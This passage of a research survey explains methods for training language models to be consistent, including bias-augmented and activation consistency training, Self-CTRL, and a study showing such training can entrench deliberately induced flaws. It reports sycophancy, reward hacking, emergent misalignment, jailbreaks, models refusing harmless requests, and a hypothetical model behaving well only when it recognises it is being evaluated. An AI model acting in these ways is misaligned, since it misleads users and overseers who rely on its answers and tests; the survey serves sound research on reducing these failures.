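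Training made "I love running" much less probable, and "I despise running" more probable, after a speaker had said they did not like running. The effects reversed when the speaker had said they did like running, so the model had not simply learned to avoid certain sentences. It became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary dialogue.

These conversations were about hobbies and jobs, so the experiment doesn't measure factual accuracy. The loss also works only when the earlier statement is in the context. It can teach a model to stick to what it has said in a conversation, but it doesn't penalize the model for contradicting that in a conversation with someone else.

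### Turning a rule into a loss

Rules such as "if it is a flower, it is mortal" can apply to a model's answers to separate prompts. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari trained models on such rules by adapting a method from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all combinations of answers that obey a rule.

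Let A be "a daffodil is a flower" and B be "a daffodil is mortal". Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.3. The rule A→B fails only if A is true and B is false. If we treat the two answers as independent, the probability that the rule holds is

$$\underbrace{0.9\times0.3}_{\text{both true}}+\underbrace{0.1\times0.3}_{\text{only B true}}+\underbrace{0.1\times0.7}_{\text{both false}} = 1-0.9\times0.7 = 0.37$$

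and the loss is $-\ln 0.37\approx0.99$. Training can lower the loss by raising B or by lowering A. With A at 0.9, the rule reaches a probability of 0.9 if B rises to about 0.89. With B at 0.3, it reaches the same probability if A falls to about 0.14. The first model has learned that daffodils are mortal, and the second has decided that they probably aren't flowers. The loss is the same for both, so logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up.

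The calculus does favour one of them, for a reason unrelated to truth. If training could adjust the log-odds of A and B separately, a small step would change B's by more than A's, in the ratio

$$\frac{p(B)}{1-p(A)}=\frac{0.3}{0.1}=3$$

So training tends to change the less confident answer to fit the more confident one. That is reasonable if the model's confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but when the model is confidently wrong, it will make other answers wrong too. In a real network, the two answers share weights, so the changes are less predictable than this.

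Calanzone and colleagues deal with the choice by adding known facts. If A is known to be true, the only acceptable combination is the one where both are true, which has probability 0.27. The loss becomes

$$-\ln(0.9\times0.3) = -\ln 0.9-\ln 0.3$$

This is the ordinary loss for training the model to answer yes to both A and B. So once the condition of a rule is known, training with the logical loss is equivalent to working out the conclusion and adding it to the training data.

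Treating answers as independent also penalizes coherent uncertainty. Someone who is unsure whether a plant is a flower could coherently give both A and B a probability of 0.5. The formula still gives the rule a probability of only 0.75, so training pushes the model away from these answers.

They tested the loss on Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The training facts concerned 7 kinds of animal, plant or object, and the test facts concerned 85 others. The same general rules applied to both sets. The table gives consistency, calculated as in the swallow example, and F1, a measure of accuracy that doesn't reward a model for calling everything false. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

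| Training | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary, facts that serve as conditions | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Logical loss, same facts plus the rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 10% of all training facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Logical loss, same 10% plus the rules | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, 75% of all training facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Logical loss, same 75% plus the rules | 0.95 | 0.98 |

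With the logical loss, the model became more accurate and more consistent on facts it had not been trained on. The score in the second row is very low because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to reject nearly everything. In the fairer comparisons further down, ordinary training on a tenth of all the facts, including some conclusions, was slightly more accurate than the logical loss, and ordinary training on three quarters of them was equally consistent. The rules therefore mainly made up for missing data. The test also didn't measure whether the model would follow a rule it had never been trained on.

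### Coherence needs an anchor

Another rule is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, treats violations of this rule as losing bets. Suppose a model gives both "Lyon is larger than Nice" and its negation a probability of 0.8. Someone who acted on those probabilities would pay 0.80 for a bet on each that pays 1 if it wins. They would spend 1.60 and get back 1, whichever statement is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

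The guaranteed loss per bet is

$$\frac{|p(A)+p(\neg A)-1|}{2}$$

which is 0.30 here. Dragonevskiy added this loss to the training of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training also penalized the model for giving a statement different probabilities in two question formats, one in Russian and one in English.

Training only on correct answers to factual questions raised accuracy on new facts from 55% to 86%, but it did not make the model more consistent about the negations of facts. The typical negation loss rose from 0.237 to 0.331, and it reached 0.282 in a larger repetition.

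Adding the penalty reduced the negation loss to 0.003 on new facts. However, in two of the four runs the model became less accurate, and did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons. Under this penalty, a model can collapse by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, which is coherent but useless, or by becoming certain of a set of compatible statements regardless of whether they are true.

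A second experiment added a loss that pulled the probabilities of known facts towards the truth and those of their negations towards the opposite value. It also kept the best checkpoint from each run. Over ten runs, the negation loss averaged 0.0015 and accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training without either addition. By the preset standard, eight of the ten runs avoided collapse. Consistency also improved on chains of comparisons, which the penalty did not cover, although the original model was already nearly consistent on them.

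Anchoring the known statements and their negations accounted for some of the improvement. Without the betting penalty, it reduced the negation loss from 0.282 to 0.118, but agreement between the two question formats improved only with the penalty.

The recipe was less reliable in a model with 7 billion parameters. The negation loss fell to zero, but one of the four runs ended with an accuracy of 51%, close to guessing. A low incoherence score can also be misleading. The untrained version of that model had almost no measured incoherence on several tests, but it assigned near-certainty to most answers, including answers about invented things.

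### Training on a model's own inferences

In Akyürek and colleagues' deductive closure training, the model finds the relations itself. The method starts from a set of statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model. The model writes more statements that follow from or contradict each one, and estimates the probability that each statement is true. A program multiplies these probabilities to find the most probable set of true and false labels that respects all the implications and contradictions. The model then trains on the labeled statements.

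In the daffodil example, the consistent sets have probabilities of 0.27 (both true), 0.07 (both false) and 0.03 (only B true), so the program would accept both statements. But suppose A implied three statements, each with a probability of 0.3. Accepting all four would now have a probability of $0.9\times0.3^3\approx0.024$, and rejecting all four $0.1\times0.7^3\approx0.034$. The program would reject A, because the three improbable consequences together outweigh one confident belief. This is a sensible way to choose which belief to drop if the model's errors are independent. If one mistake made all three estimates too low, the method would count it three times.

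The researchers tried this on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Training that started only from claims the model had written raised its accuracy at judging new claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that selects a consistent set of labels, accuracy was 77.5%. But training the model on labels for its own initial claims, without any implications or contradictions, gave 80.0%, and the 3.5-point gap between this and the full method could be due to chance.

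They also tested 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The second column below is calculated from their other three figures.

| | Called both true | Called both false | Both right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Own claims only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
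| With contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Akyürek and colleagues count only the first column as incoherent, since Zendaya might have been raised in neither country. By this measure, the full method removed almost half of the contradictions. But much of the drop came with the model answering "false" more often. The share of pairs in which both statements got the same label fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%.

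The paper proves that fine-tuning a model on its own output will improve its answer to a given question under two conditions. The model's initial claims must usually be right, and seeing a correct related claim must make a correct answer sufficiently more probable. If 80% of the initial claims are right, the second condition requires this probability to increase on average by a factor of at least $1/0.8=1.25$. The proof does not apply to subjects on which the model is mostly wrong.

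Deductive closure training also helped with the reversal curse. On questions that reversed a statement about a celebrity's parent, it scored 48.3%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On reversed descriptions, it scored only 10.7% and 15.7%. The model may have written some of the reversed sentences itself before training on them, so these gains don't mean it had learned to reverse facts in general.

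The method also helped the model draw more inferences from new information. After learning ten invented facts, the model correctly answered 42% of questions about their combined consequences with the best version of the method, and under 1% with ordinary fine-tuning. With a thousand facts, the best version reached only 15%. Because the invented facts were deliberately false, the same procedure can evidently spread a falsehood through a model's beliefs, a risk the paper acknowledges.

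In 2022, Betz and Richardson used an even simpler form of self-training with the small transformers they had trained on texts by simulated societies. These models had picked up contradictions by averaging the simulated authors' opinions. Each model repeatedly generated texts and trained on them. Its judgments about who was taller than whom became more coherent, and its confidence improved.

Unbiased samples from a model have the same mixture of opinions as the model, so a perfect learner would gain nothing from training on them. The improvement must come from how the texts were generated or from how the network generalized. The experiment measured coherence among comparisons of the same 200 imaginary players and did not test factual accuracy or new subjects.

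### Repairing answers outside the model

A developer can also correct a model's answers afterwards, without changing its weights. BeliefBank, a memory that Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, stores the model's answers along with a list of rules. When answers conflict, a program called a constraint solver reconciles them with the smallest total penalty, where overturning a more confident answer carries a larger penalty. If the penalty is the answer's log-odds, it is $\ln 9\approx2.2$ for overturning A in the daffodil example and $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ for overturning B, so the solver changes B. The system can also query the model again with relevant stored answers in the prompt. In tests by Kassner and colleagues, BeliefBank improved both consistency and accuracy.

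BeliefBank needs someone to supply the rules. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead uses a second language model to judge whether possible answers support or contradict each other. On the test facts used by Calanzone and colleagues, ConCoRD raised Macaw's consistency from 0.83 to 0.91 and its F1 from 0.81 to 0.91. Training Macaw with the logical loss produced higher scores on both, though that method had access to the rules.

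REFLEX, a 2023 system by Kassner and colleagues, has the model produce reasons for and against each possible answer, and then reasons for those reasons. A solver removes the conflicts from the resulting network of beliefs. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, with no loss and no noticeable gain in overall accuracy.

Dragonevskiy's preprint reports a test that adjusted an untrained model's probabilities by the smallest amount that made them coherent. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation. On pairs of equivalent wordings, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%, because forcing two poor estimates to agree can move the better one towards the worse.

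In one comparison, Akyürek and colleagues got better results by using the same kind of reasoning to fine-tune the model than by applying it only when the model answered. The fine-tuned model judged up to 85.5% of claims correctly, compared with 77.7% without fine-tuning. Both methods had access to the test claims in advance, but not to their labels.

With repair, a developer can change a rule without retraining the model and can inspect which answers the solver overturned. But the solver can only reconcile statements that someone has collected for comparison, and it adds computation to every answer. The original contradictions remain in the model and reappear if anyone uses it without the solver.

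### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

Logical rules constrain what a model believes at one moment, while Bayes' rule constrains how its beliefs should change as evidence arrives. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined models that had learned to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights for a user and then learned which one the user preferred. The model had to infer the user's preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops, which stayed the same in every round.

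An ideal assistant begins with a probability for every possible set of preferences $\theta$. After seeing the choice $c_i$ among the options $O_i$, it updates them:

$$P(\theta\mid\text{rounds }1\text{ to }i)\ \propto\ P(c_i\mid O_i,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\text{rounds }1\text{ to }i-1)$$

The study compared two copies of Gemma 2 9B, one fine-tuned on the flights that the ideal assistant recommended and the other on the flights that users chose. On new conversations, the first copy matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model's rate was close to the one in three expected from guessing.

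Training on the true answers worked less well because, in early rounds, the user's choice depends on preferences that nobody could yet know. The ideal assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, so it is a better example of how to use that evidence. It is sometimes wrong about the user, but a careful reasoner with the same evidence would make the same mistake. This training was still pointwise, and the coherence came from the ideal assistant that supplied the answers.

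Both copies' recommendations stayed about as good when the researchers shuffled the earlier rounds, as they should have, because the order carried no information. The copies differed more in how they used what they had learned. To test this, the researchers replaced part of each copy's internal activity with a pattern associated with a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The copy trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations scored 77% and the other copy scored 52%, where chance was 50%.

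They also read each copy's apparent beliefs from its internal values and had a program calculate the best flight from those beliefs. For the copy trained on the ideal assistant, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors came from imperfect beliefs about the user. For the other copy, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which means it had learned more about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

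## Fine-tuning a model to agree with itself across prompts

To build a loss from logical rules, a person or a model must work out which facts follow from which. Other contradictions are easier to catch. If a model tells one user that a policy works and another that it fails, a developer can see the conflict without knowing anything about the policy. Pres and colleagues argue that pointwise objectives, which ignore such conflicts, cause sycophancy and several other persistent failures. They doubt that more data will fix these failures, since developers have probably used nearly all the text they can easily get.

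### Scoring two answers together

Their remedy is a consistency function, written $\phi$. It takes two related prompts and the model's answers to them, and returns a higher number when the answers fit together better. The developer adds its expected value to an ordinary pointwise objective $L$, written here so that higher is better:

$$\max_\theta\left[L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]\right]$$

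The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. In the simplest version, $\phi$ depends on a condition $R$ that relates the prompts and a condition $S$ that relates the answers:

$$\phi=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } R \text{ holds and } S \text{ fails}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For sycophancy, $R$ holds when the two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and $S$ holds when the two answers mean the same. For paraphrases, $R$ holds when the prompts differ only in wording. Pres and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether such conditions hold.

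Suppose a model earns one point in preference training each time it agrees with a user, and two users disagree about a policy. Agreeing with both earns two points minus a penalty of $\lambda$. Giving both the same answer earns one point with no penalty, so consistency scores higher only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1. $\phi$ is the same whichever answer the model gives them both, so only $L$ can favour the true one.

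A $\phi$ that compares sampled answers also penalizes uncertainty. If a model says yes to each user half the time, its probabilities are the same in both conversations, but its answers conflict half the time, so the average $\phi$ is −0.5. The model could raise this to zero by always saying yes or always saying no, even with no evidence either way. The paraphrase loss that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities directly.

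Pres and colleagues attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every checkpoint of fully open models and found that it arises mainly earlier, in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The objective would penalize sycophancy whichever explanation is right.

One objection is that training might produce a useless kind of consistency, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything specific enough to contradict. Pres and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either combining consistency training with the usual rewards for helpful and specific answers, or applying it afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Another objection is that defining $\phi$ may be as hard as fixing each failure directly. They reply that judging whether two answers conflict is much easier than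 writing an answer that is consistent with everything else.

The worry about rigidity is harder to answer. Responses to related prompts should sometimes differ, as when a vegetarian and a meat-eater ask for a dinner recipe. A developer can write $R$ and $S$ to allow for preferences that users state, but has to anticipate which differences matter. Pres and colleagues concede that consistency could reduce performance on tasks that need flexibility, and that nobody yet knows when it makes a model more robust and when it makes the model rigid. They think some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if the model could then explain its behaviour reliably, because people might trust it with high-stakes work.

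### Copying the answer to a neutral question

The best-tested method is simpler than this framework. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 a neutral multiple-choice question and saved its reasoning and answer. They then added a remark to the question suggesting that a randomly chosen option might be correct, and fine-tuned the model to give its saved response to the altered question.

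*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

$$-\sum_{x\neq x_0}\log p_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the neutral prompt, $x$ runs over its altered versions, and $\theta_0$ are the weights before training. Every term has the same form as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The comparison between prompts enters only through the choice of $y$, which comes from a different prompt than the one the model is answering.

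Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) needs no answer key, so the saved answer may be wrong, and the model then learns to give that wrong answer whatever the user thinks. Choosing the user's suggested option at random matters because, if the suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and its answers would still depend on the user's opinion.

GPT-3.5 could argue either side of a question, depending on the prompt. When asked neutrally about the effects of an oil spill, it wrote that oil makes nutrients less available, but when the prompt favoured another option, it wrote that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. It rarely cited the prompt's hint as a reason for its answer.

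To measure this, Chua and colleagues counted how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and answer-order tests, they counted how often it changed its answer. The table gives percentages for types of question the training had not covered. The control model was trained on its own answers to neutral questions, which had no added remarks.

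| Influence on the model | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes the question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

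Training on one kind of influence also reduced the average effect of the untrained kinds by 37%, or by about 29% compared with the control. It helped little against arguments and not at all against the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that the order was unaffected because changing it adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

BCT also did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases. The test used ten versions of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if all ten agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower figure was possible. The model had learned to disregard certain remarks, which is much narrower than having a settled answer to each question.

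The side effects were small. Accuracy on neutral questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, compared with 61.1% for the control. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which may be a sign of rigidity.

The "Are you sure?" test included only answers that were correct to begin with, so it can't detect rigidity. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states in its title that this kind of training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow.

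### Matching internal values instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated the method on Google's Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared it with a version that works inside the network. Activation consistency training, or ACT, penalizes the difference between the model's internal values when it reads the altered prompt and the original model's values when it reads the neutral one:

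$$\text{average over tokens } t \text{ and layers } l \text{ of}\quad \left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{altered})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{neutral})\right\|^2$$

The average covers only the text with which both prompts end, so it leaves out the user's remark.

They first checked whether the idea could work by copying the neutral prompt's values directly into the network while it read the altered prompt. This raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT got the same model only to 64%. (The direct copying covered every position in the prompt, so it was a stronger intervention.)

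ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally well across the models. BCT did not lower accuracy on neutral questions, and raised it slightly in the two models with 27 billion parameters. Training the models on GPT-3.5's old answers instead of their own gave worse results, probably because they were copying a weaker model.

In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to the two prompts agree, while the internal values for those prompts moved further apart. ACT kept the internal values close together but did not make the saved answers noticeably more probable. A model can therefore give two prompts the same answer without processing them in the same way.

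Irpan and colleagues also used both methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. On one set of attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT lowered the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. They trained only on requests that the model already refused without a disguise. They warn that without this filter, the same training can make a model consistently unsafe.

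Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried two more internal targets. One was how much attention the model gives to each earlier token, and the other was the values inside its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. On average over five models, matching attention left only about 2% of the original bias on a held-out sycophancy test, and matching the feed-forward values left 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT.

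Gautam and colleagues' test of personas bears more directly on whether a model has one viewpoint. If a prompt contains enough harmless biographical facts about Hitler, a model may start answering as Hitler. They trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 such prompts, using its own ordinary replies as targets, along with 200 general examples. After BCT, the model no longer took on any of the 44 personas they tested, 43 of which had not appeared in training, and its normal behaviour was unaffected. Matching the feed-forward values also stopped it from adopting personas but made its ordinary replies worse. They asked the model who it was and checked whether its answers were harmful, but did not check whether its factual beliefs were the same in every context.

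In another test, a user rejected the model's answers up to twenty times in a row, which can make Gemma produce replies that resemble distress. BCT almost eliminated these replies, but all three internal methods made them more common. So the same training can make a model more stable under one kind of pressure and less stable under another.

### Agreeing with its own judgments

A model can also answer a question and then, in a new conversation, judge the same answer to be wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) found that even the best models of the time often did this. Its remedy is to fine-tune a model on its own answers and verdicts, keeping only the pairs that agree. This improved consistency on six tasks. The models also became better at answering, judging, or both, although the training used no labelled data.

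It may seem odd that a model can learn something true by agreeing with itself. Suppose it answers 70% of questions correctly, and its verdicts approve 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The share of approved answers that are correct is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}\approx0.90$$

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and the model approves 80% of those when it judges them. If it approves a smaller share of its wrong answers, the approved answers are better training examples than its average answer. But if it also approves 80% of its wrong answers, because it makes the same mistakes when it judges, the share of correct examples stays at 70%. Training on agreement improves accuracy only when the model's mistakes in answering and in judging tend to fall on different questions.

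### Matching self-descriptions to behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies the consistency function to a model's statements about itself. In the paper's opening example, Llama 3.1 8B generates a statement that it will not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but when asked for an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored, it produces one. The method trains the model on pairs of such prompts in four steps.

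1. The developer pairs a question about the model, such as how it handles requests involving discrimination, with a concrete request of that kind.
2. The model writes several self-descriptions and several responses to the request. It writes them in separate contexts, so no self-description can draw on the responses, or the other way round.
3. A program or a judge model scores each self-description by how well it fits the model's most probable response. It also scores each response by how well it fits the most probable self-description.
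4. Reinforcement fine-tuning makes the candidates with high scores more probable.

The contradiction about discrimination has two solutions. The model could start refusing such requests, or it could admit that it sometimes complies. Pres and colleagues let the developer choose by weighting two losses:

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{behaviour}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{description}}$$

Training changes only how the model behaves when $\lambda=1$, and only how it describes itself when $\lambda=0$. (This $\lambda$ is not the weight on consistency in the earlier objective.) The developer should change the behaviour if the stated principles are good, and the description if the aim is an honest report of what the model does.

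Their first experiment made honesty easy to measure. They taught a model to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and probability of landing heads. For 50 coins, the model trained on both sequences of flips and the stated probability. For the other 50, it saw only flips, and it learned to produce flips with roughly the right bias but often could not state the probability.

They then trained its self-descriptions on 40 of the coins for which it had seen only flips. The score was the log probability of the model's own flips under the bias it stated. If it produced seven heads and three tails, a stated bias of $q$ would score

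$$7\ln q+3\ln(1-q)$$

This score is −6.1 for $q=0.7$, the best possible value, and −6.9 for $q=0.5$. It does not depend on the true bias, so the model could improve it only by describing its own behaviour better.

The main test used the ten coins left out of this training. Pres and colleagues measured the fit between the stated bias and the model's own flips with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always stating the average. It rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had trained on the true biases of the 40 coins reached 0.62. With only ten coins, these figures are imprecise, but the improvement on the 40 training coins was even larger, from −0.23 to 0.65. (A negative value means that the model's statements were worse than always giving the average.)

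The second experiment used rules in ordinary language. The model described in two or three sentences how it handled a category of requests, such as attempts to elicit hate speech. Since no formula can score such a rule, several copies of the model, each following a different ethical theory, judged whether a response obeyed it. If the rule is precise, they should all reach the same verdict.

An outside auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the rules and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept under them. Before training, the model refused only 36% of the requests that its rules predicted it would refuse. After training that changed only its self-descriptions, it refused 92% of such requests. It also accepted 99% of the requests that its rules predicted it would accept, so the rules had not improved simply by predicting that it would refuse every request.

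When training changed only the behaviour, the refusal figure rose to 62%. A comparison model whose judge scored responses without seeing any stated rule did slightly better. On this test, comparing behaviour with the model's own rule was no more effective than simply judging each response.

Changing the behaviour improved safety more. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it cut the share that succeeded from 15% to 0.5%. Changing both halves cut that share to 3.5% and gave 91% on the auditor's refusal test. General knowledge stayed within about two points of its starting level in every version. But the model trained only on behaviour refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which many users would notice.

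The researchers had to keep the model from agreeing with itself in trivial ways. Without safeguards, it tended to describe every situation with the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and so doesn't help predict what the model will do. A model that claimed to refuse everything and did so would also be perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore asked for specific rules, penalized needless refusals and limited how far the untrained half could drift. The training data also has to include requests on both sides of each rule. Qwen3-8B, a more permissive model, refused so rarely that its rules about refusal went mostly untested.

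Pres and colleagues note that the method can miss rare behaviour because it compares the model's self-descriptions only with responses the model produces during training. They did not test requests designed to expose a false self-description.

The earlier position paper by Pres and colleagues also considers the objection that strong pressure to be consistent in every context might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, including how people train and test it. Such a model could recognize when it was being evaluated and behave well only then. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour should be easier to oversee, and that a deceptive policy is harder to maintain across many comparisons. These arguments are plausible but untested, and they recommend continuing to test for deception.

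### When agreement strengthens a flaw

Most of these methods use the model's own output as the standard, which is risky if that output is bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four flaws at a time. Repeating this with the smaller models brought the total to 108 flawed models. Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training to these models.

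The flaws were sycophancy, reward hacking, emergent misalignment, and reliance on a coincidental cue, such as the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews. Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, leads to bad behaviour in general. To produce sycophancy, the researchers trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, then checked whether the models also confirmed wrong ones.

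Five of the methods trained the model on new answers it wrote. One used the most confident of three answers, another used the best-ranked of several produced in different ways, and a third used answers that stayed the same in different formats. A fourth used revised drafts, and a fifth used answers with the model's own grade attached. The other two methods were BCT and ACT. The last two columns give the average change, in percentage points, in how often the flaw appeared.

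| Flaw | Runs in which the flaw became rarer, all methods | Change with BCT | Change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Coincidental cue | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy became more common in most runs, even with the methods that had reduced it in earlier experiments. The increase with BCT could be chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with normal models, whose answers to neutral prompts were usually fine. The flawed models' answers to neutral prompts often contained the flaw already, so copying them reinforced it. This explanation isn't entirely clear for sycophancy, because the neutral prompt in the paper's example asks for a greatest common divisor and contains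 no opinion to agree with.

They also proved when choosing among a model's answers will make a flaw more likely. Suppose a method draws $k$ answers, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is flawed. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be flawed as a random one, and drawing more answers can only maintain or increase that probability. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the selected answer is at most as likely to be flawed as a random one, and drawing more answers can only maintain or reduce that probability.

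For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 40% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 30% of the time. The best of three has a high score unless all three are low, so it is sycophantic with probability

$$\frac78\times0.4+\frac18\times0.2=0.375$$

With many more candidates, the figure approaches 40%. A sycophantic model may well be more confident when it agrees with the user. If so, selecting its most confident answers would make it more sycophantic.

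But this mechanism explains little of what Africa and Mani observed. In most cases they examined, the probability of a flaw varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores. The rate of flaws after selection is a weighted average of the probabilities at each score, so selection alone could not have changed it by 10 points in those cases. Yet picking the best-ranked of several answers reduced reward hacking by more than 20 points on average. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, two methods reduced reward hacking by 22 and 17 points even when they drew only one answer and so had nothing to select from.

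Africa and Mani think the main cause is that the new answers, as a group, differ from what the flawed model would normally write, and that training on them moves the model towards their style. To test this, they trained each model on its single most probable answer to each prompt, without scoring or comparing answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, so some of the benefit in the main experiment apparently had nothing to do with consistency. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points), but it rose by 4.2 points in models trained on their most confident answers and by 7.8 in models trained on revised drafts. Choosing or revising answers may therefore matter more for sycophancy than for the other flaws, although the difference from this control was not clearly significant for every method.

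They suspect that sycophancy survives consistency training because it is a simple and stable habit, which leaves the training no inconsistency to correct. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms, which made it easier to disrupt.

Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in pretrained Llama models, but changed it by an average of only −0.2 points in versions that had already gone through instruction and preference training. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means first and to test models again after consistency training. On StrongREJECT, a separate test of harmful requests, the flawed models' average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a 0-to-1 scale, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs.

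## Fine-tuning on documents that express one worldview

Consistency training uses a model's own answers as the standard, so it can reinforce their errors. A developer could instead pick a viewpoint and fine-tune the model on text that expresses it. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) did something similar by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best ones.

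### Imitating a philosopher

The researchers asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had expected. The experts therefore mistook each of the model's four answers for Dennett's about 12% of the time on average.

This shows that the model could write a passage that an expert might take for Dennett's. It doesn't show that the model had his views, or any settled views, because two contradictory answers can both sound like him. Schwitzgebel and colleagues do not claim that the model holds Dennett's opinions. They found that it sometimes answered the same question differently on different runs, and sometimes expressed un-Dennettian opinions in Dennett's style.

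A philosopher's books set out opposing views in order to attack them, so even a model that imitates the books perfectly will sometimes express those views. The books also don't cover most subjects, and on those the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. In the mixture formula, fine-tuning on one author's works gives that author more weight when the prompt resembles those works, but it doesn't directly determine the weights for other prompts.

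Dennett thought that a system has a belief if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. By that standard, a good test of a model's beliefs would depend on what the model does in many different tasks, and very little on how its prose sounds.

### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

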